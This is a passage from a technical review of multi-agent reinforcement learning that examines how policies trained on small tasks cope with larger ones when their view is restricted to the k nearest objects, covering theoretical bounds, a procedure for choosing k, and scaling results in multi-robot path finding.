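We can't use the formula to find the lowest point of the curve. With a million training steps and the rounded inputs described above, the third term is 0.5% for two visible targets, 15% for three and 82% for four. These figures overstate the danger for a neural network, because the estimate treats the visit frequencies in training and in use as random draws and assumes that the agent learns nothing about one abstract state from another. A network that has learned to handle a target at 20 metres will probably also cope with one at 21.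 The first term, by contrast, is too low. With the pursuer's twelve actions, it is already 1/4,096 for only two abstract states, which suggests that the policy needs almost no information.

### The warm–cold experiment

Mustakim and Lehnert illustrated the trade-off with a version of the children's game in which a player searches for an object and hears "warm" or "cold". The agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid. After each move, it learns only whether it got closer to the goal or farther away. The agent started within three steps of the goal in training and 50 steps away in the main test.

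The policy took the agent's most recent actions and observations as input, and the researchers varied how many steps this history covered. With four actions and two observations, each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories by up to eight.

They computed the policy by enumeration instead of training a network. For every history that could occur within a fixed number of steps from a training start, they tabulated how often each action was the best one. In the test, the agent looked up its recent history and chose each action with probability proportional to its count. If the history was not in the table, the agent moved at random. Enumeration rules out type 2 errors, so a decline in performance with longer histories could not be due to too little training.

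A history of four steps worked best. Agents that remembered only one or two steps made many more mistakes, because such a short history does not reliably indicate the direction of the goal. Mistakes increased again when the history was longer than four steps. They stayed low for histories that were in the table, so the increase came from histories missing from it.

A long history gives a direction, but it also narrows down where the agent is, and that information does not carry over to a larger task. Ten "warm" answers in a row, for example, mean that the agent was at least ten steps from the goal, which is far outside the area where training started. Eight abstract states are enough for a general sense of direction, and they work at any distance. The agent made more mistakes in total when it started farther away, but not more relative to the distance. Even from the training starts, it made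 about two mistakes, since it needs at least two moves to work out which way to go.

A second example shows that a view's content matters as well as its size. An agent in a corridor reads a sign at the start that points left or right, then receives only blank observations. A policy that remembered just the sign took the shortest path from any distance. A policy that used the whole history soon did no better than moving at random, because histories of five or ten steps had not occurred in training. The sign policy works only if training includes both signs, because an agent that had always started on the same side of the goal would not have learned what the other sign meant.

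Both experiments used lookup tables, which fail completely on unfamiliar inputs. A neural network's performance would probably decline more gradually, so its U-shaped curve could be shallower and have its lowest point at a different history length. The experiments also varied memory, not the number of visible objects.

### Guarantees based on distance

If effects take time to spread, distance suggests what the policy can safely ignore. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies agents in a fixed network, such as roads with traffic signals or people who can infect each other. Each agent's next state depends on its own action, its current state and the current states of its direct neighbours. Its reward depends only on its own state and action. The agents within $\kappa$ hops of an agent are those it can reach by following at most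 $\kappa$ links.

Let $Q_i$ be agent $i$'s action-value function. The exponential decay property holds if changing everything beyond $\kappa$ hops changes $Q_i$ only slightly:

$$\left|Q_i(\text{near},\text{far}) - Q_i(\text{near},\text{far}')\right| \le c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}.$$

Here "near" stands for the states and actions within $\kappa$ hops, "far" and "far′" are any two settings of the rest, and $\rho$ is less than 1. Qu and his co-authors proved that the property holds in such networks with $c = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$ and $\rho = \gamma$, where $\bar r$ is the highest reward. The property holds because a change more than $\kappa$ hops away needs at least $\kappa+1$ steps to reach agent $i$. From then on, discounting multiplies each reward by at most $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$, so their sum cannot exceed $\gamma^{\kappa+1}\bar r/(1-\gamma)$.

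The table shows this bound for rewards of up to 1, along with the number of agents within $\kappa$ hops on a large square grid.

| Hops | Bound with discount 0.9 (highest return 10) | Bound with discount 0.99 (highest return 100) | Agents in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 99 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 90 | 221 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 81 | 841 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 66 | 3,281 |

With a discount of 0.9, the policy must see more than 3,000 agents to guarantee an error of about 1% of the highest return. With 0.99, it must see more than 400 hops away. The bound is this conservative because it covers the case where a distant change has its full effect as soon as it arrives. In practice, most disturbances weaken as they spread. If each agent's state settles quickly whatever the starting conditions, $\rho$ falls to $\gamma\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how fast the influence of the start fades. If this influence halves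 at every step, the discount is 0.9 and the remaining constant is 1, the bound is about 0.15 at three hops. The general bound needs 40 hops to reach a similar value.

The property justifies a truncated action-value function, which uses only the states and actions of nearby agents. One way to build it is to fix all other states and actions at arbitrary values, which gives an error of at most $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$. Qu and colleagues used truncated functions to train policies that depend only on each agent's own state. Their theorem therefore bounds the error in an estimate used during training, not the return lost by hiding distant agents from a policy that was trained to use them.

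*Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also discards variables inside the neighbourhood if they cannot affect the agent's reward. It keeps the variables that affect the reward directly, then those that affect these variables one step earlier, and so on for $\kappa$ steps. Discarding the rest only doubles the bound, to 0.27 at 40 hops with a discount of 0.9. The method has to learn which variables affect which, and it needs a few episodes of data to adapt to a new environment, so it is not zero-shot.

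### Replacing distant agents with a default state

In *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022) showed how much return the policy itself loses if it sees only $\kappa$ hops in the same kind of network. Their proof comes closest to describing a mask added to an already trained policy.

They start from the best policy with a full view, $\zeta^*$, and build a restricted one by replacing every state beyond $\kappa$ hops with a fixed default:

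$$\hat\zeta_i(\cdot \mid s_{\text{near}}) = \zeta_i^*(\cdot \mid s_{\text{near}}, s_{\text{far}}^{\text{default}}).$$

The proof has three steps. It first shows that under certain conditions the best policy depends less on agents that are farther away. It then switches the distant agents to their default states one at a time and adds up the changes in the action probabilities. The total is at most $\tfrac12(\kappa+1)^{-\mu}$, where $\mu$ now stands for the rate at which the dependence fades with distance. The last step converts this change in behaviour into a loss of return of at most

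$$\frac{\bar r\,(4-3\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(4-5\gamma)}\cdot\frac{1}{(\kappa+1)^{\mu}}.$$

With a discount of 0.5, rewards of up to 1 and $\mu = 1$, the bound is 0.30 at ten hops and 0.08 at 40. For comparison, the highest possible return from rewards is 2. Any default state can be used.

The conditions are much more restrictive than this suggests. The discount must be below 0.8, which the researchers believe is a side effect of their proof. Neighbours may affect each other only weakly. The objective must also include a large bonus for randomness, with a weight $\tau$ of at least

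$$6\,\bar r\,\frac{4-3\gamma}{4-5\gamma}\,A_{\max}^2\,e,$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions available to any agent and $e$ is about 2.718. For two actions and a discount of 0.5, this minimum is about 109. At the minimum, $\mu$ is zero and a wider view does not improve the guarantee at all. Reaching $\mu = 1$ takes a weight of about 217, as well as even weaker links between neighbours. The proof also implies how random the best policy then is. With 100 agents, the probabilities of an agent's two actions would differ by less than 0.01%, so every agent would practically be tossing a coin. It is not surprising that such a policy loses little by ignoring distant agents. In the paper's simulations, the method also performed well outside these conditions, but the theorem does not explain why.

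These results depend largely on discounting. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, so delayed effects count as much as immediate ones. Exponential decay is still guaranteed if, for each agent, the influences of its neighbours' states and of its own state and action on its next state add up to less than 1. A neighbour's influence is the largest change in the probabilities of the agent's next state that a change in the neighbour's state can cause.

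The 2026 paper also identifies a drawback of wide views that applies even when the task stays the same size. If the network that estimates action values has a fixed number of features, a wider view reduces the error from ignoring distant agents but may increase the error from representing more information with the same number of features.

A poor result can also have causes unrelated to how much each agent sees. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each choose between actions a and b. They earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. If each starts out choosing a with probability below one third, gradual improvement moves both towards b, and they end up earning 1 instead of 2. Both agents have complete information throughout, so no choice of k would have helped.

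### Random samples of a large population

When many agents are interchangeable, a random sample may represent them better than the nearest few. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) studied one global agent that coordinates $n$ identical local agents. Each local agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on the global agent's state. The reward is a global part plus the average of the local parts.

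The method trains on a system with only k local agents. When it runs on a larger system, the global agent draws a new random sample of k local agents at every step and acts as if they were the whole population. Each local agent does the same with a sample of itself and k − 1 others. The inputs are therefore the same size in the larger system as in training.

This also saves memory and computation. If each local agent has two states and two actions, the table of action values grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of agents. Training with 100 agents instead of 1,000 therefore makes the table about 10,000 times smaller.

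Anand and his co-authors proved that the gap between the resulting policy and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, apart from logarithmic terms. The main part of the bound contains the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-k+1}{2nk}}.$$

For $n$ = 1,000, the gap is 0.35 with k = 4, 0.18 with k = 16 and 0.07 with k = 100. Halving the gap requires sampling four times as many agents. The values are almost the same for a population of a million. Similarly, an opinion poll's accuracy depends mainly on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

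The full bound is much larger than this factor because it also includes $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and the square root of a logarithm. For example, with a discount of 0.9, rewards of up to 1, two states per local agent and two actions for every agent, the bound is about 32 when k = 100 and $n$ = 1,000, but the highest possible return is 10. The bound does not drop below 10 until k reaches about 580. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that its dependence on the discount may be loose. In their experiments, performance improved steadily as k approached $n$, as one would expect from a method trained separately for each k.

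*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) extends the method to systems with limited communication. The global agent can observe only k local agents per step, and each local agent observes only itself and the global agent. Training alternates between the global and local policies, improving one while the other stays fixed. The algorithm accepts a new policy only if the estimated return rises by more than a set margin.

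The process ends near a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. The amount a side could still gain this way is again of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. This guarantee is weaker than the one from 2024, because an equilibrium can be far from the best joint policy. The two agents that both settled on action b are also in an equilibrium, but they get half the reward they could have had. The constants are also larger. In the example above with k = 100, the bound on the possible gain is about 260.

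Random sampling would work badly for the pursuers. Four targets drawn at random from 1,000 include the nearest one only 0.4% of the time. On the enlarged map, nearly all the sampled targets would also be farther away than any in training. The theorem excludes this problem by assuming that the local agents' possible states are the same for any population size. Random sampling therefore works well when the decision depends on an average over the population, as when a coordinator has to balance the total load, but not when it depends on a few nearby objects.

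### How far the theorems apply to a nearest-k mask

None of these theorems directly covers a mask that keeps the k nearest objects and is added after training.

| Result | What it bounds | Main assumptions | Difference from a nearest-k mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract states | Return lost on the large task | One agent, finite sets of observations and actions, the best policy for the abstract small task | Many pursuers act at once, on continuous measurements |
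| Exponential decay (Qu and colleagues) | Error in action values | Fixed network, effects that spread one hop per step | The policy's own loss is not bounded, and pursuers' neighbours change as they move |
| Default state | Return lost by the policy, including the bonus for randomness | Discount below 0.8, weak links, very random policies | Starts from the best policy for the full-sized network, not a small one |
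| Random sample (Anand and colleagues) | Return lost on the large task | Identical local agents that interact only through the global agent | Keeps random agents, not the nearest |
| Random sample with limited communication (Anand and Karmarkar) | Gain from changing one policy alone | As above, with local agents that cannot observe each other | As above, and the joint policy may be poor |

The abstract-state bound comes closer to applying for some values of k than for others. If training never included more than four targets, a mask with k = 4 would have hidden nothing, so adding it afterwards is the same as having trained with it. This is not true for k = 1. The policy learned to act well with one to four targets in its input, but in training its input contained a single target only when there were no others. With the mask, 999 others may be hidden. If the policy learned to let several pursuers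 share a lone target, it could then neglect the rest.

The default-state proof also does not address the main problem with this kind of transfer. It replaces the states of distant agents with default values instead of removing those agents, so the input stays the same length and the default entries can still take attention weight away from the relevant object.

### Choosing k by a sweep

The theorems still help in planning an experiment, since they suggest testing values on both sides of a minimum. The decay argument gives a rough starting point, which is the number of objects that could affect the agent before the discount makes their effect negligible. With a discount of 0.9, a reward loses 95% of its value in about 28 steps, so the number of objects an agent could typically meet in that time is a reasonable upper end for the sweep, though not a guarantee.

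For a mask added after training, a sweep needs no retraining and is fairly cheap. A practical procedure has six steps.

1. **List the candidates.** For a policy trained with up to four targets, test k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, one or two larger values such as 6 and 8, and no mask. The larger values show whether performance really falls once the input exceeds anything in training.
2. **Test every candidate at the training size.** With four targets on the original map, hiding some of them produces inputs of a familiar length. Most of the loss compared with the full view is then due to missing information.
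3. **Run a size sweep for each candidate.** Use intermediate sizes, such as 16, 64 and 256 targets, and save the deployment size for the end. Include every density expected in use.
4. **Use the same test problems and random seeds for all candidates.** Some problems are harder than others, and comparing results problem by problem removes much of this variation. If two candidates' returns have a correlation of 0.8 across problems, a paired comparison needs only a fifth as many episodes.
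5. **Record more than the average return.** Step 6 uses the outcome for the worst-served target, and the table below uses the share of inputs outside the training range.
6. **Choose the smallest k that does about as well as the best one.** Set the margin in advance, for example 2% of the return, and apply it to the worst-served target too. A smaller k needs fewer accurate position estimates and leaves less room for unfamiliar combinations.

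The pattern of results helps to identify the cause of a poor score:

| At the training size | On larger tasks | Unfamiliar inputs | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the full view | Poor | Few | The view is too small | A larger k, or a different ranking rule |
| Close to the full view | Declines | Many | The view is too large, or the density has changed | A smaller k, or training at the new density |
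| Close to the full view | Declines | Few | Familiar inputs have new consequences, or the task is harder | A comparison with a hand-written rule |

In the last case, changing k is unlikely to help. If the hand-written rule still works, the policy may have learned something true only of small tasks.

The best k may also change with the size of the task. If it is 4 at 16, 64 and 256 targets, 4 is a sensible choice for 1,000. If it falls from 4 to 3 to 2 across those sizes, a fixed k chosen at 64 targets will probably be too large at 1,000, and the sweep should continue to larger sizes. If performance is still rising at the largest k that training covered, the policy needs more information than its training tasks contained. It should be retrained with more objects, since masking can't give it that experience.

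If the mask is applied throughout training, the sweep takes more compute because each value of k needs its own training runs. In that case, it is better to start with widely spaced values, such as 1, 4 and 16, and add others only around the best one.

Picking the best of several noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If six candidates were equally good, the highest score would average about 1.3 standard errors above their true performance. The chosen k therefore needs a final test on new problems at the deployment size, alongside the unmasked policy and the hand-written rule.

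## What a restricted view costs and how to recover some of it

Even the best value of k can leave out an object that matters. Searching an area or dividing targets among pursuers often requires information from outside a narrow view, and a policy can't do either well when a mask removes that information. Randomness, memory, coarse maps, messages and central planning can make up for part of this loss. But most of these give the policy new inputs, which may shift as the task grows, as the original inputs did.

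### What the pursuers stopped doing

Hsu and colleagues ran an episode in which one pursuer had to track three targets. With all three in its input, the policy turned the pursuer's sensor from one target to the next and kept the uncertainty about each low. With the k = 1 mask, they explain, the pursuer would follow the nearest target and let the uncertainty about the other two grow. The policy has still learned to divide its time among targets, but it doesn't use that skill when its input contains only one.

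The researchers also tested searching. Teams of two pursuers with two targets, or four with four, started at the bottom of the map. Each target started somewhere in its own 10-by-10-metre area, and some areas were much farther away than others. The score was the number of episodes, out of 50, in which the pursuers detected every target. The k = 1 policy scored zero with both team sizes. Pursuers with a full view also found distant targets and divided the targets among themselves. They failed when they took so long that a target had moved far from its estimated position.

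A k = 4 mask would have hidden nothing in this test, so the result does not show how well pursuers with that mask would search among 1,000 targets. Hsu and colleagues say that their approach is a poor fit for tasks that fundamentally need several pursuers to cooperate, such as tracking targets whose uncertainty grows quickly.

### A target that no pursuer sees

Suppose two pursuers and three stationary targets are on a line, and a mask keeps the two nearest targets. The table shows the distances in metres.

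| | Target A (at 2 m) | Target B (at 5 m) | Target C (at 40 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pursuer (at 0 m) | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Second pursuer (at 6 m) | 4 | 1 | 34 |

Both pursuers' inputs include targets A and B but not C. C would enter the second pursuer's input only if that pursuer were closer to C than to A, which happens beyond the 21-metre point. By then B would be 16 metres behind, outside the 10-metre sensor range. The pursuer's input gives it no reason to go that far, so C can remain unattended however long the episode lasts. With a full view, one pursuer could watch A and B, which are only 3 metres apart, while the other went to C.

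Setting k to 3 would solve this case, but the problem returns for any k if k targets stay close to the pursuers and another is far away.

The pursuers' inputs are the same whether or not C exists, so no amount of training on those inputs would help. The pursuers also duplicate each other's work because they have the same visible targets and no information about which pursuer is tracking which target.

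Ranking by distance also assumes that distant objects are not urgent. Ye and colleagues give the example of a game in which the player must kill an enemy before it grows too strong. With a cropped view, the agent may not see the enemy until it is too late.

### Full and restricted views on the same task

Comparing full and restricted views on a task of fixed size separates the effect of missing information from the effect of a larger task. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents to occupy two different goals on a six-by-six grid. The agents succeeded in 89.4% of episodes when each could observe everything, but in only 31.9% when each could observe only objects within a range of three. The agents had to search for the goals, and their input covered only the last four observations, so an agent could see a goal and lose track of it a few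 steps later.

How much a restricted view lowers performance also depends on how the policy uses the information it has. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) compared two methods in a foraging game with six players and four food items on a 10-by-10 grid. One method, MA²E, had much lower returns when players could see two or four cells away than when they could see eight. The other, which describes each player's situation using learned concepts, had similar returns at all three distances. A low score with a small view therefore does not prove that the view lacks the necessary information.

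In both experiments, the agents trained with the restricted view, so performance could drop more for a policy whose view is restricted only at deployment.

### Randomness

A stochastic policy can separate pursuers that have nearly the same input. Suppose two pursuers each choose between the same two targets, and each picks the nearer one with probability $p$. They choose different targets with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 for a deterministic policy, 32% if $p$ is 0.8 and 50% if $p$ is 0.5. The real pursuers draw a new action at every step, so they do not commit to a target. But once they drift apart, each is closer to a different target, so they are likely to stay apart.

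Pursuers that choose targets independently still often leave some uncovered. If four pursuers each pick one of the same four targets uniformly at random, they cover all four only 9% of the time and miss 1.3 on average.

Randomness adds no input whose distribution could shift as the task grows, but it only spreads pursuers over the targets they can see. The k = 1 policy in the search test was the stochastic policy with a mask added, and it still never found all the targets. In the example above, the second pursuer would have to travel 15 metres away from both visible targets before it could see C, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

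### Memory

An agent without memory loses all information about an object that leaves its view. DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, measured how much this reduces performance in small grid tasks. They computed the policies instead of training them, so the reduction is not due to poor learning.

In one task, agents on a line of squares earn 200 per step on the leftmost square and 50 per step on the rightmost, and pay a penalty of 500 for sharing a square. One agent is already on the leftmost square. The other can see only one square away. It moves left until it sees that the leftmost square is occupied, then turns back towards the right. Once that square is out of view, the policy treats it as free again, and the agent turns left. It keeps going back and forth and never earns anything. DeWeese and Qu call this behavior "penalty jittering".

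Their remedy is for each agent to estimate where previously seen agents are now, share the estimates with agents in communication range, and plan as if they were correct. The policy takes into account remembered agents within a set distance, called the thinking radius. The table compares this with two policies that have no memory. One ignores agents out of view, and the other assumes that an agent leaving the view will never come back. Returns are comparable only within a row.

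| Task | Full view | Restricted view with memory | Ignores hidden agents | Assumes they never return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate to collect rewards, then reunite | 464.44 | 464.44 | 202.00 | 400.00 |
| Travel as far as possible and return to a partner | 200 | 200 | 10 | 140 |
| Reach a central point one at a time | 8.85 | 6.74 | 6.74 | −5.38 |
| The same, with a shorter view | 8.85 | −201.96 | −1,087.97 | −1,087.97 |
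| Get past a stationary agent | 73.50 | 70.93 | 70.93 | 0 |
| The same, with only a detour open | 73.50 | 70.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Two agents on a line | 2,405.00 | 2,328.05 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 |

In the last task, the agent on the leftmost square accounts for 2,000 of the return. The other agent can add 405 with a full view. With memory, it adds 328 if the thinking radius is four squares. If the radius is three, it adds only 70 because it still sometimes turns back.

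Memory cannot supply information that an agent never had. In the fourth task, the agents could not see each other until they were close enough to incur a penalty of 500 each. Memory prevented repeated penalties but not the first one. DeWeese and Qu prove that the return approaches what agents with a full view would get if all agents start in view of each other, their movements are predictable, and the policy plans far enough ahead in distance and time. They also found edge cases in which the policy with memory did worse than the simpler ones.

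The form of the memory determines how much the added input differs from what the policy saw in training. A list of remembered objects gets longer as the task grows, so it needs its own mask. A recurrent network's memory has a fixed size but has to hold more, and longer episodes can take it into states that did not occur in training. On a larger map, more time may also pass between sightings of the same object, so some memories may be older than any in training. Discarding them avoids this problem, but the agent then forgets some objects.

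The pursuers' Kalman filters already store estimates of past target positions, but the mask hides most of them from the policy. Reserving one of the four visible places for a nearby target with high uncertainty would let the policy use more of these stored estimates, but it could also receive uncertainty values unlike those in training.

### A coarse map beside a detailed view

Distant objects mostly affect an agent's general direction, so the agent needs less detail about them than about nearby ones. A policy can therefore receive a detailed view of its surroundings and a coarse map of a much larger area.

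Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2020), in *UAV Path Planning using Global and Local Map Information*, trained drones to survey an area or collect data from sensors on the ground. They centred the map on the drone, which turned a 32-by-32 map into one of 63 by 63 cells. The local view is a 17-by-17 crop of this map. The global view divides the whole map into blocks of $g$ by $g$ cells and averages each block:

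$$Y_B = \frac{1}{g^2}\sum_{(r,c)\in B} x_{r,c}.$$

Here $x_{r,c}$ is the value in row $r$ and column $c$ of the centred map, and $Y_B$ is the value that the global view shows for block $B$. With $g$ = 3, the global view has 21 by 21 cells. Using the two views together reduced the output of the network's map-processing layers from 48,401 values to 4,001, and training ran 2.5 to 3 times as fast. *Learning to Recharge* (2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the combination also performed better than the full centred map.

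This global view does change as the map grows. On a 50-by-50 map, blocks of three by three cells would give a view of 33 by 33 cells, which the trained network could not accept. Theile and colleagues trained separate networks for the larger map with $g$ = 5, which gives 19 by 19 cells. Larger blocks keep the input small but change what its values mean. A single target cell raises a block's average by 0.11 when $g$ is 3 and by 0.04 when $g$ is 5.

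*Learning Coverage Paths in Unknown Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jonnarth, Zhao and Felsberg, 2023) avoids this by fixing the scale of every map. The robot, which has to explore a building or mow a lawn, receives four maps of 32 by 32 cells, covering squares with sides of 1.2, 4.8, 19.2 and 76.8 metres around it. A cell in a given map therefore represents the same area in any environment. The four maps contain 4,096 cells, compared with 4.2 million for a single map of the largest square at the finest resolution. One or two scales were not enough for exploration.

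Averaging also makes low coverage ambiguous, because a coarse cell with little coverage may contain open floor that the robot has missed, or just obstacles. Jonnarth and colleagues added frontier maps, which mark a coarse cell if it contains at least one unvisited point next to covered ground, so a single point doesn't fade at coarser scales as it would in an average. Without the frontier maps, coverage after a fixed time fell from 93.0% to 80.6% in exploration and from 97.8% to 72.6% in mowing.

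Some distribution shift remains even with fixed scales. The policy still cannot see anything beyond the largest map, and adding a fifth map would require weights that were never trained. If the training environments were all smaller than the largest map, its outer cells always showed area outside the environment during training, but in a larger environment they would show parts of the environment itself.

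Crowding also changes a coarse map. Suppose the pursuers received a map with cells 25 metres wide. At the training density, each cell would contain one target on average, and 63% of the cells would contain at least one. At ten times the density, nearly every cell would be occupied, so a frontier-style map that only marked occupied cells would be useless. A map of target counts would remain informative, but its values would average 10, far outside the usual range in training.

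Agents seem to do best with both detailed and coarse information. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (2026) compared fine, medium and coarse representations of an agent's position. An agent that combined all three needed on average about 3,580 fewer steps than one with only the fine scale, and about 700 fewer than one with only the coarse scale. This supports coarse maps only indirectly, because the scales described where the agent was rather than what it could see.

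In the earlier example, a coarse map would also reveal target C to both pursuers. Both might then go to it and leave A and B unattended, because the map does not coordinate them.

### Messages between neighbours

Agents can send their neighbours messages about what they see or intend to do, which matters most in crowds. In *Distributed Heuristic Multi-Agent Path Finding with Communication* (2021), removing messages made little difference with four or eight agents on a 40-by-40 grid, but with 64 agents the policy succeeded far more often with messages than without.

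The message input also changes most in crowds. *Learning Selective Communication for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) found that the success rate of the same method fell rapidly as density increased. The paper attributes this to irrelevant and redundant messages, and its own agents did better by choosing which neighbours to communicate with. In *SCRIMP* (2023), each agent receives messages from the whole team, so the input grows with team size. A variant limits the communication range, which keeps the number of messages steady when density is constant, but the number still rises when agents crowd together.

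In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, 2026), each agent receives at most 13 messages, including its own, from within five cells. The agents exchange messages in four rounds before each move, and each new message combines the sender's observation with the messages it received in the previous round. The starting messages are the same for every agent, so the first round passes on no information. The other three rounds can carry information up to five cells each, or 15 cells in total, although each agent sees only five cells in any direction.

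The limit keeps the number of messages, but not their content, within the training range. If a crowd gives one agent an unfamiliar observation, that agent may send unfamiliar messages, which can affect agents three links away over the four rounds.

Messages also have to carry enough information. Hill and colleagues' agents could send one bit per step, but identifying one cell of a 36-cell grid takes at least six bits. Replacing every message with a constant lowered the success rate under the restricted view only from 31.9% to 30.3%, so the messages recovered very little of the loss. Hill and colleagues got better results on more complex tasks with longer messages that summarised each agent's planned path.

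Neighbours can also exchange estimates of the whole state. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (2025), agents that observed only their immediate neighbourhood did this and performed nearly as well as agents that observed everything, as long as the state changed slowly. This condition is harder to meet in a larger network, because information takes more steps to cross it and is older when it arrives.

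Communication also has practical drawbacks. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of path-finding, notes that methods without communication are easier to scale but can lead to more collisions in dense areas. Agents that request information only when they need it use much less bandwidth, but their control logic is more complicated.

### Assigning targets before the policy acts

A central planner can prevent duplicated work by dividing the targets among the pursuers before the policy chooses actions. The mask then keeps each pursuer's assigned targets instead of the nearest ones. If the planner assigns every target, each one is visible to at least one pursuer.

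The result depends on what the planner minimises. In the earlier example, suppose each pursuer can take up to two targets. Minimising the total distance from pursuers to targets gives A to the first pursuer and B and C to the second, for a total of 37 metres. The second pursuer then has to travel between two targets 35 metres apart, which takes 17.5 seconds each way at top speed. Giving A and B to the first pursuer and C to the second raises the total to 41 metres, but lets each pursuer keep all its targets in sensor range. A better rule would also count the distance between targets assigned to the same pursuer.

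Assignment keeps the number of visible targets within the training range if there are enough pursuers. The distances can still differ from those in training, because a pursuer may be assigned a target much farther away than its four nearest. If the planner gives each pursuer one target, and pursuers and targets are placed randomly at constant density, the average distance in the best assignment keeps growing with the size of the task, but very slowly. Distances would be much longer if most pursuers were at one end of the map and most targets at the other.

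The planner can take its position estimates from the central filters, but its computation grows faster than the team. Standard exact methods for matching pursuers to targets one to one take time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of pairs, so matching 1,000 pairs takes about a thousand times as long as matching 100. The planner can reduce its total computation by updating the assignment only occasionally, which also stops pursuers from switching targets too often.

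Planners can also be trained on small tasks. Hsu and colleagues cite work by Carion and others, who trained an assignment policy on small problems and ran it on larger ones with up to about 80 agents. But a learned planner receives information about the whole team, so it can be subject to the same distribution shift that the mask was meant to prevent.

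## Results on path-finding and routing tasks many times the training size

Multi-robot path finding and vehicle routing give the clearest evidence of how well policies with restricted views scale, because both fields have shared benchmarks and strong conventional solvers. In both, policies trained on small tasks now run on tasks thousands of times larger. In path finding, crowding limits these policies more than the number of robots does. In routing, the hard cases are those where the best next stop is not nearby.

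### From eight robots to a thousand

In multi-agent path finding, each agent on a grid either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits at each step, and no two agents may collide. A test instance usually counts as solved only if every agent reaches its goal within the time limit.

In *PRIMAL*, Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues (2018) combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a central planner, which the agents copied in about half of the training episodes. Each agent received a 10-by-10-cell crop of the map and the direction and distance to its goal. Training used eight agents on maps 10, 40 or 70 cells wide.

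On an empty map 160 cells wide, the policy solved nearly every instance with up to 1,024 agents, 128 times as many as in training. However, even 1,024 agents were less crowded than eight agents on the smallest training map, filling 4% of the cells rather than 8%.

The policy's view is cropped to nearby cells, but its distance-to-goal input can still grow with the map. On maps 80 cells wide or more, the policy did extremely poorly until Sartoretti and colleagues capped this distance at 75. Because the cap changed neither the network's weights nor the view of nearby cells, the result is unusually direct evidence that a single unfamiliar input can make a policy fail.

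Crowding was harder to fix. The policy did worse as more agents came into view, which the researchers attribute to training with a fixed number of agents. On a small map full of obstacles, it began to perform poorly with more than eight agents, while the planner it had learned from could handle 64.

### Imitation with a fixed view

*MAPF-GPT* (2024) trained a transformer to predict a central planner's actions from about a billion examples, without reinforcement learning. Each agent sees an 11 by 11 area of cells, the path length from each cell to its goal, and some data about nearby agents. The input is always 256 tokens long.

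Imitation suffers from distribution shift even at the training size, because a policy's mistakes lead to situations that the planner never got into. Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, looked for these situations in instances with 32 agents. At every 16th step of the policy's run, a fast run of the planner estimated the cost of finishing from there. The policy had made its worst mistakes where this estimate rose most between checks. A slower, more accurate run of the planner then solved the instance from that point, and the first 32 steps of its solution became new training data.

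After this fine-tuning, a network with 2 million weights matched or beat the original version with 85 million. Both networks had the same view, so the gain came from the training data.

The researchers also ran the fine-tuned policy on an empty map of 2,048 by 2,048 cells.

| Agents | Share of cells occupied | Agents that reached their goals | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.2% | 100% | 89 |
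| 131,072 | 3% | 100% | 92 |
| 524,288 | 12.5% | 100% | 128 |
| 1,048,576 | 25% | 99.9% | 512 (not solved) |

Agents failed only at the highest density, where about one in a thousand did. But the map had no obstacles, and every goal was within 64 cells of its agent's start. This limit was set to keep the runs short, but it also restricted goal distances much as the cap in *PRIMAL* did. Andreychuk and colleagues' tests with obstacles used at most 256 agents.

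The number of agents a policy can handle depends heavily on how much of the map obstacles cover. Vyaltsev and colleagues tested up to 5,000 agents on maps 256 cells wide. Their policy also learns by imitation but adds messages between neighbours. It solved every instance in which obstacles covered up to 20% of the map. With 30% covered, it solved the instance with 1,000 agents but none with 2,000 or more, although 2,000 agents fill only about 4% of the free cells.

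### Success rates as teams grow

A success rate that requires every agent to arrive tends to fall as teams grow, even if each agent does as well as before. If each agent fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the share of solved instances is

$$S = (1-\varepsilon)^N,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents. He, Duhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMAL3*, used this to explain results at constant density, with agents on 20% of the cells and obstacles on another 20%. HMAGAT, a policy trained by imitation, solved 83.5% of instances with 1,000 agents and 25% with 10,000. A constant risk per agent would have reduced 83.5% to 16%, so HMAGAT's agents were no less reliable in the larger teams.

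He et al. trained a policy with reinforcement learning, using a planner that steps in during training when an agent is uncertain. They trained it with 8 to 14 agents on maps 10 to 30 cells wide. The policy solved between 95% and 99% of instances at every size from 1,000 to 10,000 agents. It also solved one instance with 50,000 agents and one with 100,000.

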